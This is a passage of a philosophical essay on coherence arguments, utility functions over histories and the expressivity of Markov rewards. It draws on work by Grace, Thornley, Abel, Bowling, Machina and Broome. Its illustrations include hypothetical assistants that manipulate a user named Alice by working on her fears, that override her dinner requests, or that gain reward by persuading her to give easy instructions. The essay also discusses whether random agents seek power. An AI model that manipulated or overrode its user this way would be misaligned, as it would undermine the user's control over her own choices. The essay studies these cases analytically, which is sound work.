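Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while AI forecasts concern what is likely. Coherence can make some behaviour more common without ruling any out. Grace also argues that an agent can look coherent without being coherent.

Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. The other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. Similarly, a creature that twitches on the ground may have preferences that conflict with its twitching. If it notices the conflict and can change itself, it will probably stop, even though there is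 a utility function under which every twitch was optimal.

In Grace's more realistic case, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at first, but can't attend the morning classes. An observer could invent a taste that explains these choices, such as a love of agreeing to things. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have a good membership and keep her money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

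Grace expects such changes to make an agent more goal-directed, rather than only coherent in some strange way, because they will stay close to what the agent already wanted. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to come to want one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, so it will get more of what it wants. Similarly, a company that keeps rotating between three chief executives with different plans makes less progress than it would under any one of them.

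The strength of this pressure is uncertain. AI Impacts lists what has to be true before an agent changes itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- It stands to lose enough to make the problem worth fixing.
- It takes the loss as a reason to change. It could instead conclude that losing the money was good, since it approved of every trade.
- It can alter its own preferences.

Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Bales gives further reasons to expect only weak pressure toward coherence. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. An agent that is open to a money pump loses nothing if nobody runs one, and a swindler can usually find an easier method, such as lying.

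An agent may even have reason to preserve its inconsistency. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing a successor. A successor without the cycle might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so by its own preferences the successor would be paying to make things worse.

Grace's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks Shah showed that coherence is irrelevant to AI. But it assumes that the agent has preferences distinct from its behaviour, and Grace accepts that it may not apply to agents without them. A robot wired to twitch faces no internal pressure to become coherent, but an AI trained to collect money or clicks might, so the strength of the argument depends on how people build AI.

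### Whether the theorems show what people claim

In 2023, Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step in the popular argument with the slogan "there are no coherence theorems". Writers on AI had often cited theorems as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can end up with a result it considers worse than another it could have had. Thornley denies that any of the cited theorems proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, connects the four axioms with a utility function and doesn't involve losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they need further assumptions about how agents choose.

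The weakest of these assumptions concern completeness. Suppose an assistant has no preference between a cinema ticket and a museum ticket. It could be indifferent, in which case it would prefer whichever ticket came with an extra dollar. Or it could have a gap in its preferences, so that it still has no preference when a dollar is added to one ticket. An assistant with a gap might swap a cinema ticket and a dollar for the museum ticket, then swap the museum ticket for the cinema ticket alone, leaving it with the ticket it started with and a dollar less.

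Thornley's solution is the rule against accepting anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. The assistant gave up the cinema ticket with the dollar, so it now refuses the cinema ticket without the dollar. It keeps the museum ticket, which it doesn't rank below the cinema ticket, so the rule doesn't go against any of its preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this convincing and go further than Thornley, arguing that rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

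Bales suspects that the argument for completeness can succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. But he finds no true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid some disaster whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion, which may be foolish but isn't a sure loss.

Shah can find a utility function for every policy even if Thornley is right that a capable agent needn't maximise one, because Shah's claim is about behaviour and Thornley's is about preferences. The assistant with the two tickets follows some policy, so Shah's construction gives it a function. But any such function scores one history above the other or scores them equally, whereas the assistant neither prefers one nor values them equally. The function would therefore predict every trade correctly but misdescribe the assistant's preferences.

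Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine the two objections, arguing that agents don't have to be coherent and that we learn little from knowing that an agent is, since even a system that does nothing maximises some utility function. Stronger conclusions about AI usually need further assumptions, such as limits on the allowed utility functions. Bales adds that we also have to limit the agent's beliefs, because sufficiently strange beliefs can justify any action.

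### Three assistants for Alice

The vacuity objection applies fully to an agent whose principal changes her mind. Suppose Alice asked for a salad on Monday. If her assistant leaves her alone, she will ask for a burger on Tuesday. If it spends Monday night playing on her fears about her health, she will ask for a salad again. In either case, it orders dinner after she asks.

Three assistants handle this differently. The obedient one leaves her alone on Monday night and orders whatever she asks for on Tuesday. The stubborn one also leaves her alone, but orders a salad regardless of what she asks for. The manipulative one exploits her fears on Monday night and then orders whatever she asks for. Each has its own version of Shah's function, which gives one point for its behavior on Monday night and one for its order.

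| What happens | Obedient assistant's function | Stubborn assistant's function | Manipulative assistant's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone, orders the burger she asks for | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves her alone, orders a salad anyway | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Works on her fears, orders the salad she asks for | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each assistant gets the highest possible score from its own function. All three are also dynamically consistent, by the proof in the procrastinator's case. We therefore can't use coherence to decide which of them to build.

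Even the assistant that locked and then unlocked Alice's ordering app can have a fixed utility function over histories, and she still pays both fees. Writing down such a function therefore helps only if it changes how the assistant behaves.

A function with a more natural purpose can also go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that maximises the sum of a reward R(s, c) received at each step, where s is the state and c is the instruction then in force. Some instructions are easier to satisfy than others, so the assistant gains by persuading its user to give the easy ones, even though the reward seems to encourage obedience. The recommender had the same reason to convert Bob.

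Their alternative is an assistant that ranks histories only when the same instructions apply at the same times. It has a gap in its preferences between histories with different instructions, so it has no steady tendency to push its user towards one instruction or another. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale. They also abandon the repair, because an agent with gaps in its preferences has no single utility function over histories.

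If we want to keep the repair and still call the two fees a mistake, we have to judge the assistant by Alice's preferences. Grace imagines a person who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI then buys one for $15 on a Tuesday because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be coherent, but it and its owner together have done worse than they could have. The assistant that pays both fees fails by the same standard, because on both days Alice prefers leaving the app alone to its plan. The obedient and stubborn assistants both pass, since each gives Alice the dinner she wanted on one of the two days. The manipulative one passes too, unless we also count Alice's wishes about how others may change her mind.

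## Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

Shah's construction needs a utility function that can depend on everything the robot has done. Most reinforcement learning doesn't allow this, because it uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. With this restriction, some behaviour is no longer optimal for any Markov reward.

### One salad and one burger

Suppose Alice wants one salad and one burger over Monday and Tuesday evenings, in either order. If the state records only which evening it is, a Markov reward consists of four numbers: M(salad) and M(burger) for Monday, and T(salad) and T(burger) for Tuesday. Salad then burger and burger then salad should both score higher than eating the same dish twice.

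1. A salad and then a burger must beat two salads, so M(salad) + T(burger) > M(salad) + T(salad). Therefore T(burger) > T(salad).
2. A burger and then a salad must beat two burgers, so M(burger) + T(salad) > M(burger) + T(burger). Therefore T(salad) > T(burger).

No reward satisfies both conditions. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both of Tuesday's numbers by the same factor. A utility function over histories can give 1 to each mixed order and 0 to each repeat.

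*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an abstract version with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. The paper proves that no Markov reward makes exactly the two acceptable policies optimal, whatever the discount factor and however the actions move the agent between the states.

A step-by-step reward that produces one acceptable policy can still fail when an order goes wrong. If the assistant gets a point for a salad on Monday and another for a burger on Tuesday, Alice normally gets variety. But if the restaurant sends a burger by mistake on Monday, the assistant will still order a burger on Tuesday.

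Abel and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. Either ranking may leave some pairs uncompared. A ranking of trajectories can capture instructions such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point in under twenty". For each definition, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Their algorithm efficiently finds a reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.

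A Markov reward can sometimes capture part of what a designer wants. Suppose Alice will accept anything except two burgers. No Markov reward can score the three acceptable histories equally and two burgers lower, because the ties would require both dishes to earn the same reward on each evening, and two burgers would then tie as well. Giving a point for every salad ranks two burgers last, but the assistant will then always order two salads.

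*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition under which a step-by-step reward can make a given set of policies the optimal ones. Each state must have a list of permitted actions, and the set must consist of all the policies that keep to those lists. The reward is then 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. Alice's wish for variety fails this condition because both dishes would have to be on both evenings' lists, which would also permit the same dish twice.

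This condition also shows that the restriction still allows a wide range of behaviour. A list may contain a single action, so any policy that ignores the past and never randomises can be the only optimal one. The robot that always twitches is optimal for some reward. So is the assistant that pays to lock Alice's app and pays again to unlock it, because a designer could give it a point for every change to the lock.

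### What each axiom excludes

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what preferences must be like for this to hold. If someone's preferences over probability distributions of histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function u over histories represents those preferences, and each step's reward can be the amount by which it raises u. The hypothesis is then trivially true, but the reward may depend on the whole past.

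To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step and let A and B be two ways for events to continue after it. Written in terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. A step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order. (The original version uses only preferences. If γ(t) is 1, for example, the agent must be indifferent between a coin toss over "t, then A" and "B" and a coin toss over "t, then B" and "A".) Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when

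u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for some Markov reward r, where h is the rest of the history.

Alice's wish for variety violates the fifth axiom. If she had a salad on Monday, a burger on Tuesday must give higher utility than another salad, but if she had a burger on Monday, the salad must give higher utility. The axiom makes both utility differences between burger and salad nonnegative multiples of the same number, so they can't have opposite signs.

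Bowling and colleagues also describe an axiom of sequential consistency. Under this axiom, if a plan might lead to some partial history, the agent prefers the plan to continue from there with A rather than B exactly when it would prefer A to B once that partial history has happened. This is dynamic consistency expressed as a condition on preferences, and it follows from independence.

Sequential consistency rules out objectives that limit an average. Suppose Alice wants burgers as often as possible, as long as the probability of a burger is at most one half. There is an even chance that she will work late. The assistant plans a burger if she works late and a salad if she doesn't, which meets the limit exactly. Once she is working late, the plan would make a burger certain, which exceeds the limit, so the assistant abandons it. Constrained real-time reward, one of the objectives in Bob's case,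 can fail in the same way.

Alice's wish for variety satisfies sequential consistency, because an assistant that plans a salad for Monday and a burger for Tuesday will still choose the burger when Tuesday comes. Dynamic consistency therefore doesn't require a Markov reward, and arguing for consistency doesn't by itself support the fifth axiom.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds conditions to the four axioms one at a time. Each condition in the table is stronger than the one above it.

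| Condition | Form of the utility function | What it newly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The four axioms alone | Any number for each history | Preferences that run in a circle, or that reverse when mixed with a third option |
| Memorylessness | A reward and a positive multiplier for each step | Reversing a preference between two futures because of what came before |
| Additivity | A plain sum of rewards | Letting one step change how much later steps matter |
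| Path-obliviousness | The value of the last state minus the value of the first | Valuing a journey that ends exactly where it began |

Memorylessness is close to the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, but it also allows a step to enlarge later differences. Path-obliviousness would rule out travellers paying an airline to bring them back to where they started, if the state doesn't include their memories of the trip. It doesn't rule out paying both fees for Alice's app, because she ends up with $4 less, which is a different final state, and the axioms allow a utility function to prefer that state.

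Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that if the present state holds everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also hold everything needed to compare possible futures. I don't think this follows for an agent that serves somebody else. Alice's request on Monday to be refused burgers doesn't affect whether the restaurant can deliver one on Tuesday, so a state designed for prediction could leave the request out. But it would have to include the lock on the app, which Alice doesn't care about for its own sake.

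### A theory with almost no restriction

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and normally maximises a discounted sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces that sum with a utility function over the whole history of interaction between agent and environment. The function only has to be continuous, which means that we can approximate the utility of an endless history as closely as we like from a long enough beginning.

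Without continuity there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, so it can always do better by waiting one more step. But if it never takes the action, it gets nothing.

Requiring continuity does little to answer the vacuity objection. If there are finitely many actions and observations, every utility function over histories of a fixed, finite length is continuous. Over endless histories, a function that gives 1 if the agent follows a policy forever and 0 if it ever departs from it isn't continuous, because no finite beginning rules out a later departure. But a function that gives 1/2 for following the policy at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on is continuous, and it makes the twitching robot optimal again. AIXI's preference for short programs doesn't prevent this, because it applies to environments,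 not utility functions.

Under the theory, the designer also decides what an unfinished history is worth, since some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing observations. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later weight is half the one before. Always choosing the safe action is then worth 1. If stopping means death, with no further reward, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating a stop as ignorance about what comes next, with the agent assuming the worst. Since the lowest possible reward here is 1, always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

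### A short memory

Between these extremes, a designer can add a few facts about the past to the state. Recording what Alice ate on Monday is enough to capture her preference for variety. The assistant then gets a point on Tuesday for ordering the other dish, so it corrects the restaurant's mistake. Pitis's shrinking weights are another small summary of the past.

Engineers can build such a summary with a reward machine, which has a fixed number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and gives rewards that depend on those moves. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. Reward machines and several others can each express a task that none of the rest of that group can. Arbitrary functions of the trajectory can express far more, but they are generally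 intractable to optimise.

For some tasks, no fixed amount of memory is enough. If Alice wants exactly as many salads as burgers over a long period, the assistant has to track the difference between the two counts. A machine with too few states will treat some histories as the same even though they call for different orders.

We can count the policies that a short memory rules out. Suppose that on each of three evenings Alice asks for a salad or a burger, and the assistant then orders one of the two. If its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, it could face 2 situations on the first evening, 8 on the second and 32 on the third. That makes 42 situations and 2^42 policies, or more than four trillion. Now suppose that the state records only her first request and tonight's, and that the assistant's orders don't affect what she asks for later. There are then four states, so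 apart from ties, only 16 policies can be optimal under a Markov reward.

Those 16 policies include obeying tonight's request, holding Alice to her first request, and always ordering the opposite of what she asks for. Limiting the memory removes nearly all the policies, but the perverse ones remain.

Designers usually give an agent a short memory because it can't learn a separate value for every possible past. They may also have evidence about which facts matter. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drops the common assumption that people judge each step of an agent's behaviour independently. Its reward models learn from labels on whole trajectories, so they can capture how earlier steps affect the judgement of later ones.

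### A penalty on complexity

Another option is to allow every utility function but treat complicated ones as less likely. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this when deciding whether to describe a system as an agent with a goal or as a device that merely reacts. In the general version of their method, a device whose description takes ℓ bits gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, and goals can get weights the same way. Bayes' rule then combines these weights with how well each description predicts the system's behaviour.

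They tested a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The triangle's path can be explained as that of a device, whose next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it, or as that of an agent, which usually takes the quickest route to one of the balloons. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability each explanation gives the path, so lower values mean better predictions.

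| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | 64.5 | 92.1, or 30.3 if the goal may change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of 6.85 means that the straight path is about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The path with a change of direction most resembles the problem of a principal who changes her mind. An observer of that path will conclude that the triangle is a device if he assumes it always has the same balloon as its goal, but an agent if he allows for rare changes of goal.

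This penalty doesn't rule out any utility function, but few functions receive a small penalty. There are only about two million descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so functions that short can single out at most two million of the four trillion policies for Alice's three evenings. For most policies, Shah's function takes about as many bits to write down as the policy does.

This restriction is useful for predicting a system, since a short description that fits a long record is unlikely to fit by luck. It is less useful for deciding what to build. "One point for every change to the lock" is a very short description, and "maximise clicks" is shorter than any full account of what Alice would approve of. Orseau and colleagues point out another weakness. A single program could translate any goal into the corresponding device, so describing an agent as a device adds at most that program's length to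 the description of its goal. They suggest counting computing time as well, which would penalise such translations.

### Goals drawn at random

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we can predict about an agent if we know only that it maximises expected utility. He treats its utility function as a random draw and makes three assumptions about the probabilities. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must not change a utility function's probability, no range of utility functions may be ruled out in advance, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. He justifies all three as ways of expressing ignorance about the agent's goals.

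These assumptions are enough for some predictions. Suppose one option lets the agent bring about every lottery that the other allows, and some more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the option with the larger set of lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses that option with probability 1.

In other cases, we can't predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from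 the second. The more likely choice depends on how common each type of agent is, which we can't determine without knowing something about what agents value. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem.

Utility over whole histories weakens the positive results too. In Tarsney's model, free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent could read a report and then act as if it hadn't. But if the outcome is the complete history, reading a report and ignoring it is a different outcome from never reading it. Neither choice's set of options then contains the other's, so the two can be compared only by how many histories each leaves open and with what probabilities.

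Alice's first example has three histories: the assistant leaves the app open, locks it for good, or locks and then unlocks it. If we know nothing about its utility function, each history is equally likely to be the best. The assistant therefore has a one in three chance of paying both fees, and we can't conclude from this prior that doing so would be a mistake.

Other priors give more specific predictions. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score a policy by comparing how likely it is to arise from optimising a random reward with how likely it is to arise from choosing a policy at random. In small random environments, policies chosen at random stayed in the same state more often, and this was the clearest sign of them. A random prior can therefore help predict behaviour, but only if the rewards in real systems resemble the random ones. Tarsney does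 not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will look like random draws.

### Redefining the state

One objection is that all these restrictions are arbitrary, because they depend on what we include in the state. Alice's wish for variety had no Markov reward until we added Monday's dinner to the state. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the two-state example in a similar way, by constructing a richer state. The reduction theorem from Bob's case shows that putting the entire past into the state works for any utility function over histories.

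The other two restrictions have the same weakness. Complexity depends on the language of the descriptions, and a random prior depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the outcomes are "salad" and "burger", a random agent orders a salad half the time. If we count a burger in a bag and a burger in a box as separate outcomes, it orders a salad only a third of the time.

I think the objection is right about the word "Markov" on its own, which excludes nothing until somebody says what the state is. It is weaker once the state is fixed. Abel and colleagues assume that the designer is given an environment whose states are already fixed, so she can learn from their theorem that the system doesn't record enough for her task. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) offers another solution, proving that for any set of deterministic policies, some Markov reward can pick out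 that set if the reward may consist of several numbers instead of one. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra freedom requires breaking at least one of the five axioms.

Fixing the state in advance also lets us test whether an assistant is maximising a step-by-step reward, because the assistant may then do something that no reward on that state can explain, such as ordering different dishes on two evenings when the state was the same and it wasn't indifferent between them. If we chose the state after watching the assistant, we could always add whatever fact makes its behaviour look optimal.

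For an agent with a principal, a designer can also restrict which parts of the state may affect the score. Suppose the score for Alice's assistant can depend only on her dinners, her money and her requests, and must be higher when she has more money and the rest is the same. Locking and unlocking the app gives her the same burger after the same requests as leaving it alone, but costs $4 in fees, so no permitted score makes it the best plan. Adding more facts to the state doesn't remove this restriction. A designer who wants the score to depend on the lock too has to argue that Alice cares about it, and if she does, paying both fees may not be a mistake.

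## A mother who tosses a coin

The designer of Alice's assistant kept the lock out of its score because Alice doesn't care whether anyone has locked an app. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about which facts may count toward utility, and one of their standard examples is a mother with two children and one treat. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) describes a mother who would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. Once the coin has landed, she refuses to toss it again. She seems to break two rules of rational choice. If the outcomes are described more fully, she breaks neither, but adding enough detail could make anyone's choices fit the rules.

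### What a fair toss changes

In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz calls the children Abbie and Ben. He adds that the mother would pick Ben if she had to choose between them. Suppose Abbie wins on heads and Ben on tails.

The mother prefers Ben having the treat to Abbie having it. By independence, she should keep that preference if each outcome is combined with a 50% chance of Ben having the treat instead. The first combination gives Ben the treat for certain and the second is the coin toss, so she should prefer Ben for certain, but she prefers the toss. No utilities for the two outcomes can produce this ranking, because the toss is worth their average, which can't exceed both of them. If Abbie having the treat is worth 10 and Ben having it is worth 11, the toss is worth 10.5, which is less than giving the treat to Ben.

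She also seems to be dynamically inconsistent. Suppose the coin lands heads. If she cares only about who gets the treat, she now prefers Ben to Abbie, so she abandons her plan. If she may toss again, she prefers that to giving either child the treat. She would feel the same after every toss, so, like the procrastinator, she would never stop. Machina's mother gives Abbie the treat. But she then turns down a toss she preferred a minute earlier, although the treat and the children are the same.

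Both problems disappear if the outcome includes how the child got the treat. Suppose the mother adds 3 points when a child wins it in a fair toss.

| What the mother does | Average score if only the child counts | Average score if a fair win adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it to Abbie outright | 10 | 10 |
| Gives it to Ben outright | 11 | 11 |
| Tosses once and gives it to the winner | 10.5 | 13.5 |
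| Sees Abbie win, then gives it to Abbie | 10 | 13 |
| Sees Abbie win, then gives it to Ben | 11 | 11 |
| Sees Abbie win, then tosses again | 10.5 | 10.5 |

With the scores in the last column, she tosses once and keeps to the result. She no longer violates independence, because the toss isn't a mixture of the two outright gifts. "Ben wins the treat" is a different outcome from "Ben is handed the treat". Since she uses one function throughout, the proof from the procrastinator's case applies to her too.

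The second toss earns no bonus because it isn't fair. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that tossing again after one child has won would favour the other. If the mother tosses again only when Abbie wins, Ben's overall chance is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and Abbie's is 1/4.

The exact wording of the bonus matters. Suppose it went to any child who won the latest toss. After heads, giving Abbie the treat would score 13 and tossing again would average 13.5, so the mother would keep tossing until Ben won. She would be consistent, because she would have planned this from the start and would carry it out, but Abbie would have no chance of getting the treat.

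### Hammond and Machina on the past

The economist Peter Hammond has defended a view he calls consequentialism since the 1970s, beginning with work on people whose tastes change. In Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), a decision is a tree whose branches are choices and chance events. He imposes three main conditions:

- Behaviour depends only on which consequences are achievable, so two trees that offer the same consequences call for the same results.
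- At any point in a tree, the agent chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- The agent has a rule for every possible finite tree with consequences of the given kind.

Hammond proves that such an agent has a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If its choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, it maximises expected utility. He derives independence from conditions on how people act over time, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed it.

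The mother can still care about a toss that is already over, because Hammond (1992) puts no limit on what a consequence may include. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, he explains that each path through the tree has a history of ethically relevant events, which he sums up as a single consequence at the end of the path. Even if the mother looks only ahead, she sees two different endings, one in which Abbie gets what she won and one in which she doesn't. This is the same as scoring whole histories. Hammond thinks most critics of expected utility have overlooked this flexibility, though he counts Machina among the few who understood the theory.

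Machina responds by dropping the requirement to look only ahead. He keeps the outcomes simple and lets the mother's ranking of what remains depend on the risks she has already taken. On his view, a risk that didn't materialise is gone because somebody has borne it, much as a meal is gone because somebody has eaten it. The meal still affects how much that person wants dessert. Similarly, Ben has already had his chance, which is a good reason not to give him another.

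A designer who follows Hammond must put every relevant fact about the past into the outcomes and keep one utility function. Machina's approach lets the designer leave the past out of the outcomes, but the agent must then remember it when ranking what remains. Both agents give Abbie the treat. Machina's approach also allows more kinds of preference, because the mother needn't rank lotteries by the average utility of their results. Suppose she prefers an even coin both to one that favours Abbie nine times out of ten and to one that favours Ben as strongly. A utility function over histories can reproduce this only if the histories include the odds, because otherwise the even coin's score is halfway between the scores of the two biased ones.

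On Machina's view, an agent can therefore start with almost any ranking of plans and stay consistent with it by letting the past affect its later choices in the right way. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) still regards preferences of this kind as irrational when no expected utility function can represent them. But he accepts that a feeling of regret can be part of a consequence, so he disagrees with Machina less than it first appears.

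In *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, Verbeek argues against Hammond that a consequentialist can't include fairness in the outcomes, because consequentialism is essentially forward-looking. Consequentialism would then exclude fairness, guilt and regret from people's deliberations, so Verbeek concludes that rationality doesn't require consequentialism.

Bradley and Stefánsson have an example in which the choice of model seems to matter more. A third child, Cara, is standing next to the freezer. An ice cream is worth 10 to her but only 9 to Abbie or Ben, who are upstairs, because it will melt a little on the way. The mother wants to toss a coin between Abbie and Ben, so that two children have a chance of getting the ice cream instead of one being certain to get it. After the toss, the ice cream is still worth more to Cara than to the winner. If only the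 ice cream counts, the mother then gives it to Cara, and if she foresees this, she doesn't toss the coin.

Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, since people often use coins to be fair and then accept the result. They suggest that the toss benefits both children by giving each a chance, and that the mother would destroy this benefit by ignoring the result. Describing the benefit as a past one that still matters breaks Hammond's rule, while describing it as part of the final outcome formally keeps the rule. With a bonus of 3 for honouring the toss, the winner's ice cream scores 12 and Cara's scores 10. The behaviour is the same under either description, and Bradley and Stefánsson see no need to choose between them.

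Some experimental evidence suggests that people's sense of fairness depends on what has already happened. Andreoni, Bernheim and Naecker (2018) found that their subjects most often chose equal chances before a draw and then switched to equal results afterwards. The researchers also examined whether subjects wanted to commit themselves in advance and how they planned for each possible result. They found strong support for the view that subjects were consistent over time but didn't judge by consequences alone, rather than that they failed to keep to a plan. Unlike Machina's mother, these subjects didn't honour the draw, so the experiment supports his general view more than his example.

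### A lottery that can't exist

Adding the toss to the outcome undermines the usual method of measuring the mother's utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that she can rank every lottery over her outcomes. Those outcomes now include "Abbie gets the treat without any chance process" and the same for Ben. Schwarz points out in his textbook that an even lottery between these two is logically impossible, because a lottery is a chance process. We can hardly expect the mother to have a preference about it, so we have to give up completeness or some of the other axioms.

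The same difficulty affects Hammond's requirement that the agent have a rule for every possible tree. If a consequence includes the path that led to it, we can't attach it to the end of a different path. Any utility function over full histories has this problem, so a designer can't simply derive the scores for Alice's assistant from preferences over lotteries.

Schwarz recommends a theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker that replaces lotteries with statements such as "Abbie or Ben gets the treat outright". The mother can consider how much she would welcome that news without having to imagine an impossible lottery. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, reply that this theory has demanding assumptions of its own. It also separates what people want from what they believe less cleanly than the standard theory does, unless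 utilities have no upper or lower limit.

### Rules for telling outcomes apart

If the mother may count the toss as part of her outcomes, other people may add whatever details excuse their own preferences. To limit this, the philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we treat two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other.

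His example is Maurice, who is deciding how to spend a holiday. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, so his preferences run in a circle. Maurice could reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. He would then have four options, and his preferences among them wouldn't be circular.

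Under Broome's rule, this reply succeeds only if it is rational to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. If turning down a climb is cowardly, and cowardice should be avoided, Maurice has a good defence. Otherwise, the two ways of staying at home count as a single outcome and he has violated transitivity. The mother has a stronger case, since most people think fairness is a reason to prefer one way of handing out treats to another.

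The obvious objection is that nobody can apply this rule without deciding what is worth caring about, whereas decision theory was supposed to test only whether preferences fit together and leave their content to the agent. Broome accepts that the rule requires this judgment. He argues that transitivity excludes nothing unless reason sometimes requires people to be indifferent between two things. Without such requirements, consistency therefore places almost no limit on what people may prefer.

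James Dreier's alternative avoids judging the agent's preferences. He treats two outcomes as different when the agent actually prefers one to the other. He objects that, under Broome's rule, an observer might find a respectable reason that the agent never had. If Maurice has never thought about courage and chooses erratically, he isn't rational just because a braver man could have made the same choices.

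Broome's rule would reject a utility function that rewards Shah's robot for each twitch, because nothing justifies a preference for twitching. Dreier's rule would allow it if the robot really wanted to twitch, though a robot wired to twitch may not want anything. Both rules depend on what an outcome contains, unlike the formal restrictions on reward, which depend on whether a score adds up step by step.

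Schwarz rejects all such limits in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. Suppose reason requires a woman to be indifferent between two things, but she wants one of them more and pays to get it. Under Broome's rule, she violates expected utility theory. Schwarz replies that she does what she should, given what she wants, and that her desire is at fault. He makes the same criticism of Gustafsson's rule, which treats outcomes as the same when reason requires indifference between them.

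Schwarz thinks the dispute is mostly about words. Economists want to predict what people buy, so they define utility over goods and money, which makes a person who cares about fairness a counterexample. Philosophers want a general account of how to act on any set of goals. Their version rules out behaviour only once we know something about the agent. For example, we can safely assume that players at a world chess championship want to win, so we can recognise their mistakes.

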